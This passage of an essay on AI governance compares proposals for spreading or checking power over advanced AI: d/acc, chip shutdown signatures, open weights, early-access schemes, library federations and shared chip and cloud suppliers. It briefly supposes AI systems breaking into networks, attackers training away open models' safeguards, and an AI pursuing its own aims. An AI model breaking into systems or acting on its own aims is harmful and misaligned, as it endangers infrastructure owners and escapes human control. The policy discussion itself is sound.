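Bostrom also proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts this but wants to do it without a stronger central authority, a view he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that people can govern themselves most easily where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, and that where attack is easy, they fight until somebody strong enough to protect them also rules them.

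Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People carry small devices that detect the new virus in the air, buildings routinely filter their air, and hospitals everywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a device warns them and stay at home when they test positive. The virus dies out within two months without anyone having to wear a freedom tag. Buterin objects to the tag because a central authority can be the source of danger or error. He cites how slow the World Health Organization was to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air.

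This approach works only where someone can invent a defence in time. Bostrom pointed out that with some weapons, destruction may have a permanent advantage over defence. Buterin found another objection more compelling, that AGI may arrive in about three years, before the whole world could be equipped with air filters. His first answer is legal liability. Courts could make users, companies that offer AI as a service and developers pay for harm. Buterin adds the owners of equipment that an AI system breaks into, a group that others have neglected. A power company that risked paying for the consequences of a break-in would have a strong reason to secure its network.

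If liability was not enough, Buterin would require industrial AI chips to have a shutdown mechanism. Each chip would stop unless it received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two during an emergency. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and leave another's running.

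This proposal is surprisingly centralised for a decentralised philosophy. None of the three bodies could decide what anyone did with AI, but any one of them could halt the industry by refusing to sign, and might demand something in return for its signature. Armies would also have to use the chips, but Buterin himself thinks that governments normally exempt armies from safety rules and that armies are the most likely cause of an AI disaster.

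Open weights spread AI further than any charter could, because the developer publishes the model's trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. The developer cannot cut off a user it dislikes or quietly change the model's advice, and a university can study the model without asking permission. But an attacker can train away the model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

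Open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average.

That delay can help everyone except those trying to restrain the owner of the newest system. If the gap is six months, anyone can do in September what the best closed model can do in March, so software companies and hospitals have six months to prepare. But a journalist or an opposition party would also be six months behind the government's supplier, and that lag matters more the faster AI improves.

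Better home computers also widen access to AI. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, reports that new laptop chips can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which she describes as approaching frontier capability. She warns that running a model on a laptop doesn't necessarily shift power to the user, because a vendor can still write and revise the permissions under which the model runs. Open weights solve that problem for people able to change the model, but everyone else has to trust whoever prepared their copy.

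### A state too strong or too weak

Bostrom fears that states cannot control individuals, while Hadshar and Davidson fear that nobody could control a state with the only AGI project. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) treat these as two ways of leaving what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor. In the corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside it is either a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes its people or an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect them from one another.

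AI could strengthen the state or weaken it. The political scientist James Scott argued that governments can regulate only what they can measure. They have spent centuries collecting registers of births, land and income, and an AI system that reads every record and camera feed as it arrives would let officials see far more. But AI could let a private group direct thousands of software agents and perhaps outperform public institutions. People might then stop turning to the state for services or order, and the state would lose authority even if nobody attacked it.

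Bullock and colleagues describe the corridor as a moving balance. When factory work strengthened mass protest, for example, democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. On this view, the number of centres of power matters less than whether the state and the rest of society gain strength at about the same pace. Tocqueville's combination of a strong central government and strong towns fits this view fairly well.

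The corridor is more useful as a warning than as a guide to policy, because nobody knows where its limits are. A president can always claim that the country is close to anarchy and needs more surveillance, while his opponents can claim that it is close to despotism. Bullock and colleagues propose remedies that include technology that protects privacy, human oversight inside government agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. They also accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use the most powerful tools for coordinating people, much as governments restrict dangerous biotechnology.

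### Who should be able to break into computers

In August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious text messages and forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The group found that the link in them would have turned his iPhone into a listening device, using spyware that its maker sold only to governments. Apple fixed the flaws the spyware used within about two weeks, which protected other iPhone owners. The discovery did much less to protect Mansoor, whom the UAE arrested the following year. Still, the case shows why governments should not be the only ones with knowledge of hacking.

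In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. It disrupted around a third of the NHS trusts in England. The program used a flaw in Windows that the American National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered and kept secret for its own operations. Somebody had obtained the agency's tools and published them in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

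Suppose an AI system could find such flaws in a few minutes. If a single state project had the only copy, the president could read his opponents' messages, and groups like Citizen Lab would have nothing comparable to search with. If everyone got it on the same day, criminals would have an advantage over hospitals, because they would need only one flaw that worked, while a hospital would have to repair all of them without switching off machines that patients needed. Secrecy would not reliably prevent this, since the NSA's tool was secret until somebody published it.

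Companies that make widely used software could get the system first and release patches before the public got it. This would help only if hospitals installed the patches, which many had not done in 2017. If a government chose the first users, it could leave out researchers who might discover its spyware, so independent groups would need guaranteed early access.

### Few builders and many users

That order of release is one example of a mixed design, in which few organisations build the most capable systems but many use or inspect them. Forethought suggests two others. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue to build models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

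In the first arrangement, the central project could weaken the companies by giving them worse models, perhaps in retaliation for complaints. In the second, the central body could favour one developer but would have no model of its own to use against the public. The second seems better for preventing domination, because the central body has the power to reject while others do the building. However, it also gives a thief several places from which to steal a model.

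Hadshar and Davidson would also stop the leading developer from pulling too far ahead by making it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Both rules follow the classic advice to keep rivals strong enough to resist, but the second would worsen the security problem by putting copies of a powerful model in more hands.

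Companies and officials have been improvising their own rules for who gets access to AI models. Stanger reports that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it. She accepts that this may have been responsible but objects that one company made the decision alone. In June President Trump signed an order under which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that the NSA selects by a classified process. The government showed the rules privately to a few companies and will not publish them. The order adds an outside examiner, but neither the public nor a developer that has not seen the rules can tell whether the NSA applies them fairly.

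In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for. The new body would test models for dangerous abilities, and developers would eventually have to pass its tests before releasing a model in the United States. Stanger expects it to fail as Facebook's Oversight Board did. Facebook paid for that board, decided what it could review and rewrote its own speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it. The comparison is a little unfair, since brokers cannot simply leave FINRA and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body with a similar public supervisor would be harder for companies to ignore than Facebook's board was.

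### AI as a fourth party

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think most regulation wrongly treats AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. But AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what people read. They propose to treat some of these systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. They would then trace five kinds of power among the four actors and design checks between them. The five are economic, epistemic (what people know), narrative (the stories people hear), authoritative and physical power.

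The framework can reveal when competing companies depend on the same AI model, which a list of the companies would not show. Suppose three banks use one model to judge loan applications, and it wrongly rejects a shopkeeper. All three banks turn her down, so competition no longer gives her the protection that Hayek expected from it, even though no bank has a monopoly.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow the idea of separate powers in several layers from the American Constitution, and their plan is polycentric in the same sense as Ostrom's irrigation systems. They differ from Madison on what counts as a party. His senators resisted a president because they had ambitions of their own. An AI system that does what its owner wants does not add an independent party, and counting it separately could give the owner a second voice. A system that pursued its own aims would be a real fourth party,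 but people would have good reason to keep it out of government. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that calling AI an actor describes what it does and does not make it a person. On that reading, the useful checks are those that people, the state and companies hold over AI systems, and courts should treat any check that an AI system exercises as belonging to whoever controls it.

### A federation of libraries

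Stanger, a political scientist who writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wants to build a different arrangement from below. Today one company trains a model, owns the computers it runs on and sets the rules for its users. She wants AI to keep four promises:

- **Tiering.** People would have to prove their identity to use the most dangerous abilities, while the rest stayed open to everyone.
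- **Privacy.** Operators could prove what software they were running without being able to read what users did with it.
- **Federation.** Local bodies would run their own systems and connect them through shared technical rules.
- **Portability.** Users could take the history they had built up with one AI provider to another, as they can keep a telephone number.

In Stanger's example, a county historical society runs a small AI system that covers a century of land records and newspapers. When a resident asks about her grandmother's farm, the system points her to the box and folder that hold the evidence. The resident notices a wrongly dated photograph, and her correction goes into the archive. The society limits the system's computing power and must vote every three years to keep it. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries that could do something similar, and Stanger prefers them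 to universities because universities increasingly rely on AI companies for computers and money.

Tocqueville would have recognised the society's board, the vote and the practice they give its members, but he would have been less comfortable with the funding. Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, which charities could pay. The full federation would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or at most about 2 per cent of what the largest cloud companies now spend on infrastructure each year. She describes this full sum as public investment, and a government that funds thousands of local AI systems can threaten to withdraw the money.

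Small library systems would also do little to restrain a frontier developer or an army. They could give people a trustworthy alternative, which would make it harder for one company to decide what everybody reads. But someone would still have to train the models these systems are built on. If a large company did, its mistakes and biases would reach every library at once, unless the libraries chose models from different developers.

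Stanger's best evidence that ordinary people can govern technology comes from Taiwan. In 2024 its digital ministry asked a representative group of 447 citizens how platforms should deal with fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 percentage points after they discussed the drawbacks, while nearly nine in ten favoured labels on AI-generated content. The government put much of this into law within months. The citizens judged a technical proposal after hearing the arguments, as Mill hoped the public could. But the ministry chose the question and decided what to do with the answer, so the citizens could advise the government but not restrain it.

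Decentralised plans also face strong political resistance. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht argues that governments have usually let a technology spread only when they failed to see its importance in time, as with the internet. He adds that they have already noticed AI. Companies expect to earn more from systems that work on their own than from tools that help people. Leicht thinks advocates of wide access must show that a rival country would not win by centralising. One way would be to separate civilian AI from military AI, though he suspects the same abilities will serve both.

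### Rivals with the same supplier

Competing developers may be less independent than they look. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use to train models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Google designs its own AI chips, but TSMC makes those too. Stanger notes that one frontier developer has promised to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider.

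A cloud provider can shut a customer down. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and the site was offline for about a month. A frontier AI developer would find it even harder than Parler did to switch providers, because few companies have enough suitable computers. Still, a provider that expects $250 billion from one customer has a stake in that customer's survival, so it could not lightly threaten to cut off service.

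The developers also share investors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and sells it computing power. A minority shareholder usually cannot tell engineers what to build, but it could discourage one developer from starting a damaging public quarrel with another.

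Whether such rivals are independent depends on the danger. OpenAI could expose a false safety claim by Anthropic, and would gain customers by doing so, even though Microsoft has invested in both. Either company would find it harder to expose Microsoft. Two developers that rent the same computers can make different decisions about training, so one may avoid the other's mistake. But an attacker who broke into those computers might reach both developers, and a war that closed TSMC's factories would hold back almost every developer.

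The leading American developers are also subject to the same government, which weakens the case for relying on several projects alone. The rival projects Hadshar and Davidson describe protect the public well against a company that breaks away from the rest, but would protect it much less against a president who could give all of them the same order under the Defense Production Act or put the same clause in every military contract. Developers in China are outside the president's control, but Stanger points out that their own government reviews their models before release. People who had already downloaded an open model could keep using it even if every company in the country obeyed the president, but this also means no government could take it away from someone who used it to attack a hospital.
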